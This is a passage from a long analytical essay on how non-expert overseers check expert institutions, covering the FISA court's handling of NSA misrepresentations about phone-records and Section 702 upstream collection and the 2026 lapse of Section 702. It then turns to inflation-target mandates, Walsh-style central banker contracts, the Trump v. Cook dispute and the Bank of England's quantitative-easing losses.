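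Justice Department lawyers discovered the error on 9 January 2009, when they asked at a briefing how the alert list worked. Their department had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the programme, but as far as NSA records show, the subject never came up. The lawyers sent a follow-up email the same day and notified the court on 15 January. The NSA tried to repair the list, loaded the wrong set of numbers, and shut the process down on 24 January. Alexander maintained that none of the agency's intelligence reports had come from searches that began with an unapproved number.

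### Judge Walton's order

Walton could reject the NSA's reading of "archived data" without understanding the software. The agency decided when to archive a record, so on that reading it could have avoided the rule whenever it liked. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), he wrote that the interpretation "strains credulity".

He also had evidence that earlier fixes had failed. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the rule. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to confirm they were entering the database. One analyst who had not installed the change ran five more improper searches, and two others then used 280 unchecked numbers, apparently with the new version in place. In February 2009 NSA staff found a second automated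 tool that had been breaking the rule since May 2006.

On 2 March Walton concluded that the government had violated the limits so "frequently and systemically" that this part of the programme "has never functioned effectively". The Justice Department had asked him to leave the existing order alone and not to use his contempt powers. Walton let the NSA continue collecting records because officials insisted the records were vital, but barred it from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each request. The agency could search without prior approval only to counter an imminent threat to life, and then had to tell the court by five o'clock on the next business day. Walton required a review of the entire system and a sworn statement that its technical repairs had passed tests before he would consider restoring normal access.

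Walton had real control over the system even though he could not inspect it. He withheld its use until people who could inspect it had done so, which gave the NSA a strong reason to hurry.

The NSA assembled a team of engineers, lawyers and analysts, who drew a diagram of the whole system, divided it into 248 sub-components and checked them against 93 requirements (NSA, 2009). They found nine new areas of concern. The agency's compliance office had never audited one database of call records because it did not know the database existed, although later sample audits of past searches found no improper searches. The NSA had also marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved without the legal review that the court required. Analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could see search results with Americans' details left in. The reviewers attributed the problems to "a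 basic lack of shared understanding" among the staff responsible for operations, technology, law and oversight. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court also ordered weekly reports in July on what the NSA was sharing with outsiders.

The Department of Justice reported the results in August and said it expected to ask for normal searching to resume. It also made a stronger case for the programme's value, citing 27 full investigations. Walton had been unimpressed in March by three preliminary ones in nearly three years. In September the court again let the NSA decide which numbers met the rule.

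### Whole bundles of messages

Two years later another judge, John Bates, learned that the court had misunderstood a second programme. Section 702 of the surveillance act, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. Once a year the court reviewed a certification containing the procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collected. The NSA got most of the messages from internet companies, but it took some directly from the internet's main cables and switches, a method it called "upstream" collection.

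Since 2006 the government had told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that upstream collection picked up individual messages that were to or from a target, or that mentioned a target's address. On 2 May 2011, with the annual renewal pending, the Justice Department sent Bates what it called a clarification. The court recorded that the NSA was taking in entire "transactions", which could include content unrelated to the target. When someone opens a webmail inbox, for example, a single transaction may carry parts of many messages. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2012), the court said the government had "materially misrepresented" the collection.

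Bates ordered written answers within a week. *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013), by the surveillance blog emptywheel, sets out the sequence. The government replied on 1 June, and on 8 July Bates told senior Justice Department officials that he had serious concerns. He most needed to know how many messages between people inside the United States the NSA was collecting, since Section 702 did not allow agencies to target such messages. The NSA said its equipment could not reliably separate them, and Bates had no means of testing that claim.

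### Counting by hand

Under pressure from Bates, the NSA drew a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million it had collected upstream in the first half of 2011. Analysts examined the sample by hand and found that 5,081 of the transactions contained more than one message. Ten of these included at least one wholly domestic message.

At the same rate of collection, the NSA would take in 26.5 million transactions a year, about 525 for each one in the sample. The ten bundles in the sample therefore imply about 5,000 a year, or between 2,000 and 10,000 after allowing for chance.

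Bates then noticed that the analysts had not checked whether the transactions they classed as single messages were domestic. The NSA gave no estimate for these, but said that domestic messages should be no more common among them than among the bundles. Bates calculated an estimate himself in a footnote. He applied the rate for the bundles, 10 in 5,081 or 0.197 per cent, to the single messages, which made up about 90 per cent of the 13.25 million transactions, or 11.9 million. That gave up to about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year, on top of those in the bundles.

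Sampling measures what a system does without requiring anyone in court to know how it works, so a judge can use it for any system whose output people can check one item at a time. Even if the analysts had found no domestic messages in 50,440 transactions, Bates could have been 95 per cent confident that the true figure was below about 1,600 a year.

But the NSA drew the sample and its own analysts read it, so Bates still had to trust that they had chosen at random and recognised what they saw. His opinion also compared upstream collection with collection from internet companies, but those numbers are now out of date. In *Don't cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers* (Savage, 2017), the *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage advised specialists who had long relied on the comparison to stop citing it.

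On 3 October 2011 Bates ruled that the NSA's procedures for handling the bundles violated both the surveillance act and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The agency had proposed to keep messages for at least five years even when they had no direct connection to a target. Domestic messages were a tiny share of the total, but Bates did not accept that this excused collecting so many of them. He also noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme.

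The government had 30 days to correct the faults or stop that part of the collection. NSA's *FAA Certification Renewals With Caveats* (2011), an internal note, told staff about the deadline nine days after the ruling. By the end of October the agency had new procedures for holding the transactions most likely to contain domestic messages in a separate store, from which only specially trained analysts could release them. Anyone who recognised a domestic message had to have the transaction purged, and the agency cut the usual limit on keeping upstream data from five years to two. Bates approved the changes on 30 November.

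Bates also won a concession over the messages already in the NSA's databases. A federal statute makes it a crime to use the results of surveillance that the user knows to be unauthorised, and he asked the government to explain how it applied to those messages. Government lawyers argued that it did not, but in April 2012 the NSA decided to purge everything it could identify as upstream data from before the new procedures.

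### What the judges could not check

Walton and Bates did well once they had the facts. They compared the government's statements with its orders, noticed implausible explanations and missing categories, and imposed conditions that changed what the NSA did. In the deterrence inequality from the start of this history, *d* is the chance that an inspector recognises a deviation. Their *d* was higher than one would expect of lawyers facing a system of 248 parts. The weakness was *p*, the chance that a deviation reached them. In both cases, they learned of the deviation only when the government reported it, years after it began. Walton told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government gave it and lacked the capacity to investigate violations itself.

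The court also could not see whether a fix worked. Savage (2017), in *FOIA*, reports that the NSA never properly implemented the solution Bates had accepted. In 2016 the government disclosed that analysts had been searching upstream data for Americans' communications far more often than the court had known, although the 2011 procedures forbade such searches. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the agency for an institutional "lack of candor". In the spring of 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, which greatly reduced the number of bundles. Bates might have demanded that in 2011, but he would have had to weigh the loss of intelligence against privacy while relying solely on the government's account of the messages' value.

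Neither judge held anyone in contempt. The NSA lost access, time and data, which evidently mattered to it as an institution, but the court did not penalize the individuals who had written or passed on the false descriptions.

### What an approval rate measures

Critics of the court usually begin with its approval rate. Between 1979 and 2012 the government applied for roughly 34,000 surveillance orders, and the court refused 11.

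In July 2013 Walton explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that that number was misleading because the published figures counted only final applications. The government first submits a draft, which the court's staff lawyers question and a judge reviews. Officials often revise the draft, or drop it when they learn that the judge is unlikely to approve it. The court then began to count the changes, and found that from July to September 2013, 24.4 per cent of matters involved substantive changes that resulted from its questions or actions.

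Since 2015 the administrative office of the federal courts has published annual figures that give more detail.

| Year | Applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Refused in part | Refused in full | Share modified or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 | 21% |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 | 29% |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 | 25% |

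The surveillance court changes a quarter of what it receives, so it does not approve requests automatically. But some of those changes may be small, such as an extra reporting requirement, and all of them concern what the government chose to show the judge. The court approved the phone-records programme about a dozen times before anyone told it what was on the alert list.

A better test is whether judges catch factual errors in applications. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved all four FBI applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. When the inspector general examined 29 other FBI applications, the bureau could not produce the supporting file for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, an average of about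 20 each. The department judged almost all of these immaterial. The inspectors found them by comparing the applications with the FBI's files, which judges do not ordinarily see.

### The leaks and the outside advocates

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the secret phone-records orders, obtained from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Less than three months earlier the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The public learned of the court's most forceful decisions only because Snowden broke the secrecy rules. The government declassified Bates's 2011 rulings in August 2013 and Walton's order later.

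The leaks also exposed the legal reasoning to opponents for the first time. The surveillance court had approved the bulk collection of phone records for seven years before one of its judges, Eagan, wrote a full opinion explaining why the statute allowed it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York heard both sides and held that the statute did not allow it. The courts probably differed in part because the surveillance court had heard only one side. The judges' lack of engineering knowledge does not explain the difference, because the dispute was over the meaning of the word "relevant", which judges are trained to interpret.

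The phone-records provision was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which helped push Congress to act. Congress let the provision lapse for a day, then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The act also required the government to review the court's significant rulings for publication, and it gave the court a panel of outside advocates with security clearances. A judge must appoint an advocate when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate, and may also appoint a technical expert.

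The advocates have had some effect. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former prosecutor, argued that the FBI should not be free to search Section 702 data for information about Americans in ordinary criminal cases. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed but ordered the bureau to report when agents found and reviewed information about Americans through such searches. In 2018 advocates objected that the FBI was not recording which of its searches concerned Americans or why agents made them. Judge James Boasberg agreed on both points, an appeals panel largely upheld him, and the FBI changed its procedures.

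An advocate in 2006 would very likely have contested the legal basis for collecting everyone's phone records. The problem with the alert list would have been harder to catch, because advocates work mainly from the government's description of a system, and the description given in 2006 was false.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency, is better placed to check facts. Its five members have security clearances and can question officials and read classified files. In January 2014 three of the five members concluded that the phone-records programme had no adequate legal basis. The board also examined the cases that officials cited as successes. It could not identify one in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States.

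Walton had asked about the programme's value in 2009 but could obtain only sworn statements from the agencies that ran it. The board reached a very different answer because it could trace each claimed success through the files. The board did not oppose surveillance in general, and its second report, in July 2014, found Section 702 valuable and its core lawful, with some reservations about how agencies handled Americans' communications.

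In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member when it needs three for a quorum. One of the three was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and so one of the few people in the oversight system who could have read the code. If the president can dismiss such an expert, the expert is independent of the NSA but not of the president, to whom the agency answers. Felten and a colleague sued, and the case went to Walton, sitting as an ordinary trial judge. He ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his ruling that July.

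### The lapse of Section 702

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Members of Congress can use one without understanding upstream collection, and it requires the intelligence agencies to justify the power again. Section 702 has had such a clause since 2008.

By the 2020s the argument had moved from what the NSA collected to who searched it. Agencies target foreigners but also collect their messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search these messages for an American's name without a warrant. In 2022 the court criticised a batch search covering some 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. When Congress renewed the law in April 2024, a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, and Congress instead turned the FBI's internal approval rules into law. The bureau reported 119,383 searches about Americans in 2022, 5,518 in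 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the privacy site anoni.net.

The renewal lasted two years, and Congress then moved the expiry date to 12 June 2026. That spring President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Sledge (2026) writes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for the law collapsed. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that on 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess. Section 702 expired the next day.

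Collection continued because the court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and under the law's transition rules an approval already in force lasts until its own expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that internet companies must still comply with the directives they have received or risk contempt, and that they keep their protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The government has not published the court's March order, although the two leading members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked in April for its release.

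After that date, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. The court handled 1,318 applications in 2018 and could consider only a small fraction of that many targets, so expiry would end the programme in anything like its present form. A week before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, both committee chairmen, had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

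The fight since November has been largely about timing. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, and the new Congress is likely to be friendlier to a warrant requirement, so supporters of the existing law want to act before it convenes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting until early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". The heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general have told Congress that delay endangers lives.

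Demand Progress's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the use of the defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long pressed for changes to the law, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

The transition rule has probably helped the reformers. It made the lapse safe enough for reluctant members to accept, and it gives the next Congress about ten weeks to write a new law before collection has to stop. On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had still not agreed on whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

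## Inflation targets as a way for legislatures to direct central banks

A parliament that oversees a central bank can check the results for itself, because a separate statistical office publishes the inflation rate every month. The judges who oversaw the NSA had to take the agency's word for what its systems did. A central bank's decisions are much harder to judge than its results. The bank sets a short-term interest rate that affects the rates on mortgages and business loans, and a higher rate slows price rises, usually after a year or more. Choosing the rate requires forecasts and models that few legislators could assess, even with every document in front of them.

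Since 1990 many governments have given their central banks an inflation target and let bank officials set interest rates. This is a mandate, in which politicians set the goal and officials choose the methods, much as Weber recommended.

### Why politicians gave up interest rates

Parliaments seldom voted on interest rates. In Britain, the chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister) set them until 1997 and answered to Parliament. New Zealand's central bank worked under a 1964 law. Its goals included growth, social welfare, trade, full employment and stable prices (Walsh 1995, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*), and a bank with that many goals can nearly always claim to have met one.

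The standard argument for taking monetary policy decisions away from politicians applies even if they understand economics. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) showed that a policymaker who is free to choose each year will produce too much inflation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) reduced the argument to a few lines of algebra.

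Workers and employers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. The government gains too, because inflation shrinks the real value of its debts. Barro and Gordon estimated that one point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of US public debt by about $10 billion. The policymaker's payoff is

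*b*(π − πᵉ) − ½*a*π²

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, *b* is the benefit of each point of surprise, and *a* sets how quickly the harm from inflation grows. People have already fixed their expectations when the policymaker acts. One more point of inflation then brings *b* and costs about *a*π, so the policymaker stops where the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*. With *b* = 4 and *a* = 1, that is 4 per cent.

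| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 0 | −16 |

The policymaker would like to create jobs by delivering 4 per cent inflation when people expect none. But people understand this incentive and expect 4 per cent, so the inflation creates no jobs when it comes. Everyone would be better off if the policymaker could not inflate. Choosing zero inflation while people still expect 4 per cent would be worse than delivering it, because the surprise would put people out of work.

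Concern for reputation helps a little. Suppose that people who have been fooled once expect 4 per cent inflation the next year, then trust the policymaker again. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 this year and loses 8 next year, so one who cares less about next year than this year will cheat. If *w* is the weight on next year relative to this year, the lowest inflation that reputation can sustain in this model is (*b*/*a*)(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*), or about 0.2 per cent when *w* is 0.9 and 1.3 per cent when *w* is 0.5. A minister with an election approaching probably has a low *w*.

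The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, objected that the central bankers he knew did not try to push unemployment below its sustainable level. If he is right, *b* is close to zero for them. His objection seems to me stronger against penalising central bankers than against taking the decision away from elected politicians. Richard Nixon's White House recordings, for instance, show him pressing the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election.

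### Walsh's contract

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treated the central banker as an agent and looked for the contract that would remove the excess inflation. The answer ties the banker's reward to the inflation rate. If the banker loses *b* for every point of inflation, the payoff becomes

*b*(π − πᵉ) − ½*a*π² − *b*π

The penalty cancels the gain from an extra point of inflation and leaves only the harm, so the banker chooses zero inflation and people expect it. The payoff rises from −8 to 0. Someone has to estimate *b* to draw up the contract, but after that the principal only has to read a published number.

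The contract also leaves the banker free to respond to events that the government cannot assess. Suppose that without a contract the banker would choose inflation of 6 per cent in a recession and 2 per cent in a boom. The penalty lowers both by 4 points, to 2 and −2 per cent. Inflation then averages zero, but the banker still allows more of it in a recession, which a law fixing inflation at zero every year would prevent.

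Walsh acknowledged that the simple contract works only if the central banker weighs unemployment against inflation as society does. He also acknowledged that a government that cannot keep a promise of low inflation might not keep to the contract either, although repealing a statute in public is harder than quietly changing policy. Walsh argued that the bank should not choose its own goal because, in the model, a central banker with that choice would ignore unemployment entirely, however much society cared about it.

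Governments have preferred other penalties to fines. Walsh showed that a rule dismissing the banker when inflation passes a set level can have the same effect as a fine. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) found that an inflation target can also remove the inflation bias and looks much easier to implement, though it leaves inflation too variable. According to *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper, that drawback grows when the government is unsure what the banker wants.

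### Three mandates

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 closely resembled the contract Walsh later published. The act made price stability the bank's sole objective. The finance minister and the governor signed a public agreement defining price stability as inflation between 0 and 2 per cent on the government statisticians' consumer price index. The agreement allowed for misses caused by changes in import prices, export prices or indirect taxes, or by natural disasters or livestock disease. The governor alone was responsible for the result and could lose the job for failing.

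In *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an optimal central bank contract?* (1995), Walsh concluded that the act works as a dismissal rule but does not remove all the excess inflation, because a government that can renegotiate the target has a reason to set it too high. Inflation, in double figures for much of the 1980s, was below 2 per cent by the end of 1991. It went above the target range in 1995 and 1996, and the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. Something like the renegotiation Walsh described happened in December 1996, when a new coalition government raised the top of the range to 3 per cent.

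Britain had an inflation target from 1992, but the chancellor still set interest rates. In May 1997, days after Labour won a general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave that power to the Bank of England. The Bank of England Act 1998 assigned it to a committee of nine, four of whom the chancellor appoints from outside the Bank. The Treasury must restate the target in writing at least once a year, and the target has been 2 per cent since December 2003. If inflation is more than a percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and when inflation should return to target. The governor must write again after three months if the gap persists. The governor wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1 per cent.

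Since 1977 the US Congress has required the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but it has not set a figure for any of them. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2 per cent inflation target in 2012.

| | New Zealand, 1989 Act | Britain, 1998 Act | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Price stability | Price stability, then growth and employment | Employment, stable prices and moderate long-term rates |
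| Who sets the inflation target | Minister and governor | Chancellor | Federal Reserve |
| Who sets interest rates | Governor | Committee of 9 | Committee of 12 voting members |
| After a miss | Possible dismissal | Open letter | Nothing specified |

The broader American mandate guards against a central bank that focuses only on inflation. However, when unemployment and inflation call for different interest rates, officials can defend a wide range of rates as consistent with the law. Congress then has to judge their reasoning, which a single inflation target was supposed to make unnecessary.

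### Did the mandates lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and above 7 per cent in Italy, Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent central banks did not have visibly lower growth or higher unemployment.

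Adam Posen replied in a series of papers in the 1990s that politics might explain both central bank independence and low inflation. Where the financial industry strongly opposed inflation, governments granted central banks independence and also supported the high interest rates that kept prices stable. After accounting for that opposition, Posen found that independence explained little of the remaining difference in inflation between countries. If Posen was right, a country that copied Germany's central bank law would not necessarily get Germany's low inflation.

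*Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan, 2003) compared seven countries that adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the seven, but it had started higher there, and countries with unusually high inflation tended to move back towards the average with or without targets. Among countries that started with similar inflation, those with targets did no better.

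Some evidence from Britain avoids the problem of comparing countries. Spiegel (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, used inflation-linked government bonds to measure investors' expectations. Expected inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point after Brown's announcement, before the Bank had time to change anything else. Barro and Gordon's model predicts this, though one announcement by one new government is weak evidence. I doubt that targets were necessary for low inflation, but they did give legislators a standard for judging the bank without following its reasoning.

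### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Shortages after the pandemic, and then the energy shock from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, pushed British inflation to 11.1 per cent in October 2022, the highest for about 40 years. In May 2021 the Bank of England had forecast a peak of about 2.5 per cent, and in November 2021 it forecast a peak of about 5 per cent in April 2022. Inflation that April was 9 per cent. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee began raising its interest rate, then at 0.1 per cent, in December 2021.

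Andrew Bailey, the governor, wrote to the chancellor about every three months from September 2021 until early 2024. He blamed mainly energy and supply shocks, and successive chancellors replied by reaffirming the target and their support for the committee. The letters drew attention to a missed target that was already obvious. Because they came from the agent, a chancellor who used them to judge whether the Bank should have acted sooner was relying on the Bank's own defence.

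In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing board commissioned a review of the Bank's forecasting from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke was a leading expert and did not depend on the Bank for his career. His review, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, though other forecasters had made similar errors. It criticised out-of-date software and serious shortcomings in the main model, and made 12 recommendations, which the Bank accepted. But the Bank had set the review's terms, which did not include judging whether its interest-rate decisions had been right.

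No member of the committee lost their post for missing the inflation target. Liz Truss promised to review the Bank's mandate while campaigning to become prime minister in 2022, but left office after 49 days without changing it. New Zealand, which had the toughest law on paper, reappointed its governor, Adrian Orr, in November 2022, when inflation was above 7 per cent. Orr resigned in 2025 amid a dispute with the government over the bank's funding. In the United States, the Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as Federal Reserve chairman by 80 votes to 19 in May 2022, when inflation was above 8 per cent.

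In the deterrence inequality, inspection and recognition of a miss were both certain, but the penalty *F* was close to zero. This leniency was partly reasonable, because punishing every miss would have meant punishing bad luck as well as bad judgement. Inflation rose steeply in countries with different mandates, which suggests that shocks and shared forecasting errors mattered more than any one bank's incentives. Legislatures could see from the published number that a bank had missed its target, but they would again have needed an expert to judge whether a competent bank would have hit it.

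The mandate still directed the Bank. The committee raised its rate 14 times in a row, to 5.25 per cent in August 2023, although this made mortgages more expensive for voters before an election. Inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024. A chancellor setting rates might have done the same, but would have had much more reason to stop early.

A target can also be wrong for the circumstances. In *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, Persson and Tabellini (2024) study economies where interest rates have fallen to zero and the central bank can cut no further, as happened after the 2008 financial crisis. The public would then benefit from expecting more inflation, so a simple penalty on inflation is counterproductive. They recommend a somewhat higher target that applies only when rates are above zero. They also consider holding banks to account for inflation at least as important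 as finding the best policy rule, and say that how to do so in practice is a new and difficult question.

### Dismissing central bankers

President Trump has tried to control the Federal Reserve more directly. In August 2025 Bill Pulte, a housing official in his administration, accused Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, of mortgage fraud. Cook had described two properties as a primary residence in 2021, before joining the board. Trump announced that he was firing her. No president had tried to remove a governor since Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Cook denies fraud, and her lawyers have called the description an "inadvertent error" (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Trump says he cannot trust her to tell the truth, while Cook says he wants to force the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates.

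Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Cook*, five of the nine Supreme Court justices let Governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. They held that courts can review the president's reasons, that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, and that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The majority worried that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would have that threat in mind when they voted. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook amount to cause.

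On the same day, the Court ruled in another case that presidents can generally dismiss senior executive officials at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the president had shown sufficient cause, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

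The power to appoint officials had meanwhile proved a weak way to control interest rates. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice as chairman, took over in May 2026. On 16 September the rate-setting committee voted unanimously for the first increase in three years (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). The new range was 3.75 to 4 per cent. Inflation was 3.4 per cent and had been above 2 per cent for more than five years (Pringle, 2026, *It's a raise against Trump*). Trump called the committee "very political" and said that rates were too high.

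In October Trump set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to hear the allegations against Cook. The members are his top economic adviser, the head of the federal employment-discrimination agency and his choice for labour secretary. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported on 17 November that her lawyer had called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The White House has set the hearing for 14 December and says it may go ahead without her, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

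A power to remove officials may or may not strengthen control, depending on what they must do to keep their posts. Under Walsh's dismissal rule, they must keep inflation down. If they must instead please a president who wants lower rates, the threat of removal works against the mandate Congress wrote. Suppose that, on top of Walsh's penalty, this threat makes each extra point of inflation worth 3 to a banker who wants to stay in office. With *a* = 1, the banker chooses 3 per cent. People who know about the threat expect 3 per cent, so the inflation does not create the extra jobs the president wanted.

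Inflation targeting can fail badly, as it did in Turkey. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after a large rate increase. The next governor cut rates while inflation was rising, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, although the bank's official target had stayed at 5 per cent throughout. World energy prices explain some of the rise, but far from all of it.

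Defenders of a removal power can fairly complain that American inflation has exceeded the target for years and no official has lost a job over it. But neither the charge against Cook nor Trump's criticism of the September increase is about her letting inflation run too high. Congress could make persistently missing the target a cause for removal, with exceptions like New Zealand's, or drop the protection against removal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that eliminating this protection "must occur through the legislative process", in a concurrence quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

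An elected government can also overrule its central bank without dismissing anyone. Walsh accepted that democratic governments are entitled to some influence over monetary policy, but wanted them to give any instructions publicly. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury direct the Bank on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No chancellor used the power in 2022, when inflation reached 11 per cent, and none has used it since.

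## Quantitative easing and parliamentary questioning of central banks

An inflation target lets legislators judge one result of a central bank's work. Since 2009 the Bank of England has also bought hundreds of billions of pounds of government bonds. These purchases affected the public finances and the distribution of wealth, for which the Bank has no targets. Members of Parliament who wanted to know whether the purchases were worthwhile had to ask the Bank, usually at committee hearings.

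### How bond purchases work and why they lose money

In March 2009 the Bank of England cut its main interest rate, Bank Rate, to 0.5 per cent and saw little room to go lower. It still wanted to stimulate the economy, so it turned to quantitative easing, which the Bank of Japan had introduced in 2001.

A House of Lords Library briefing (2021) describes how quantitative easing works. A subsidiary of the Bank of England buys a government bond (a gilt) from an investor such as a pension fund. The fund receives a deposit at a high-street bank, and that bank receives reserves, which are deposits at the Bank of England. The Bank creates these reserves for the purchase and pays Bank Rate on them. Its buying pushes up the price of gilts, which lowers their yield, the return to anyone who buys at the new price. Other interest rates tend to fall too. The pension fund may also spend its cash on shares,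 which raises their price and makes their owners richer and more willing to spend.

The Bank makes a profit when Bank Rate is below what the gilts pay and a loss when it is above. Suppose the subsidiary buys a gilt for £100 and earns £2 a year on it. With Bank Rate at 0.1 per cent, interest on the reserves is 10p a year, leaving a profit of £1.90. If Bank Rate rises to 4.5 per cent, the interest is £4.50 a year, leaving a loss of £2.50.

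The Bank could sell the gilt, but investors who can earn 4.5 per cent elsewhere would pay only about £80 for it, a loss of £20. If the Bank keeps it and Bank Rate stays at 4.5 per cent, the Bank will lose £2.50 a year for ten years, which is also equivalent to losing about £20 today. Selling therefore brings the loss forward without making it much bigger, so a politician who stops the sales to save money will save less than the yearly accounts suggest.

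### The bill for the Treasury

By the end of 2021 the Bank had bought £895 billion of bonds, equivalent to about 40 per cent of Britain's annual output. Of these, £875 billion were gilts. The Treasury had agreed to cover any losses and receive any profits. According to the Bank of England's *APF annual report 2025 26*, the two sides first expected to transfer the money when the scheme ended, but in November 2012 they agreed to start earlier.

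The Treasury received £123.9 billion. Interest rates then rose, and in October 2022 the Treasury had to start paying money back. Four years later it had returned all but £13.1 billion, and more payments are likely.

In August 2026 the Bank of England's *Asset Purchase Facility Quarterly Report* (2026) estimated the lifetime loss at about £120 billion if interest rates follow market expectations, or £60 billion if they fall to a level the Bank considers normal. It also gave a more favourable figure that included the government's savings from cheaper borrowing. Bloomberg's *QE Will Cost UK Taxpayers Nothing in the Long Term, Bailey Says* (2025) reported that the governor, Andrew Bailey, had made the same argument in November 2025, when the Bank was under growing pressure over the losses. In November 2026 the Bank also counted income from banknotes.

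| Published | What the Bank counted | Estimated lifetime effect on public finances |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Payments to and from the Treasury | −£120bn to −£60bn |
| August 2026 | The same, plus cheaper government borrowing | −£70bn to +£65bn |
| November 2026 | The same, plus banknote income | +£40bn to +£130bn |

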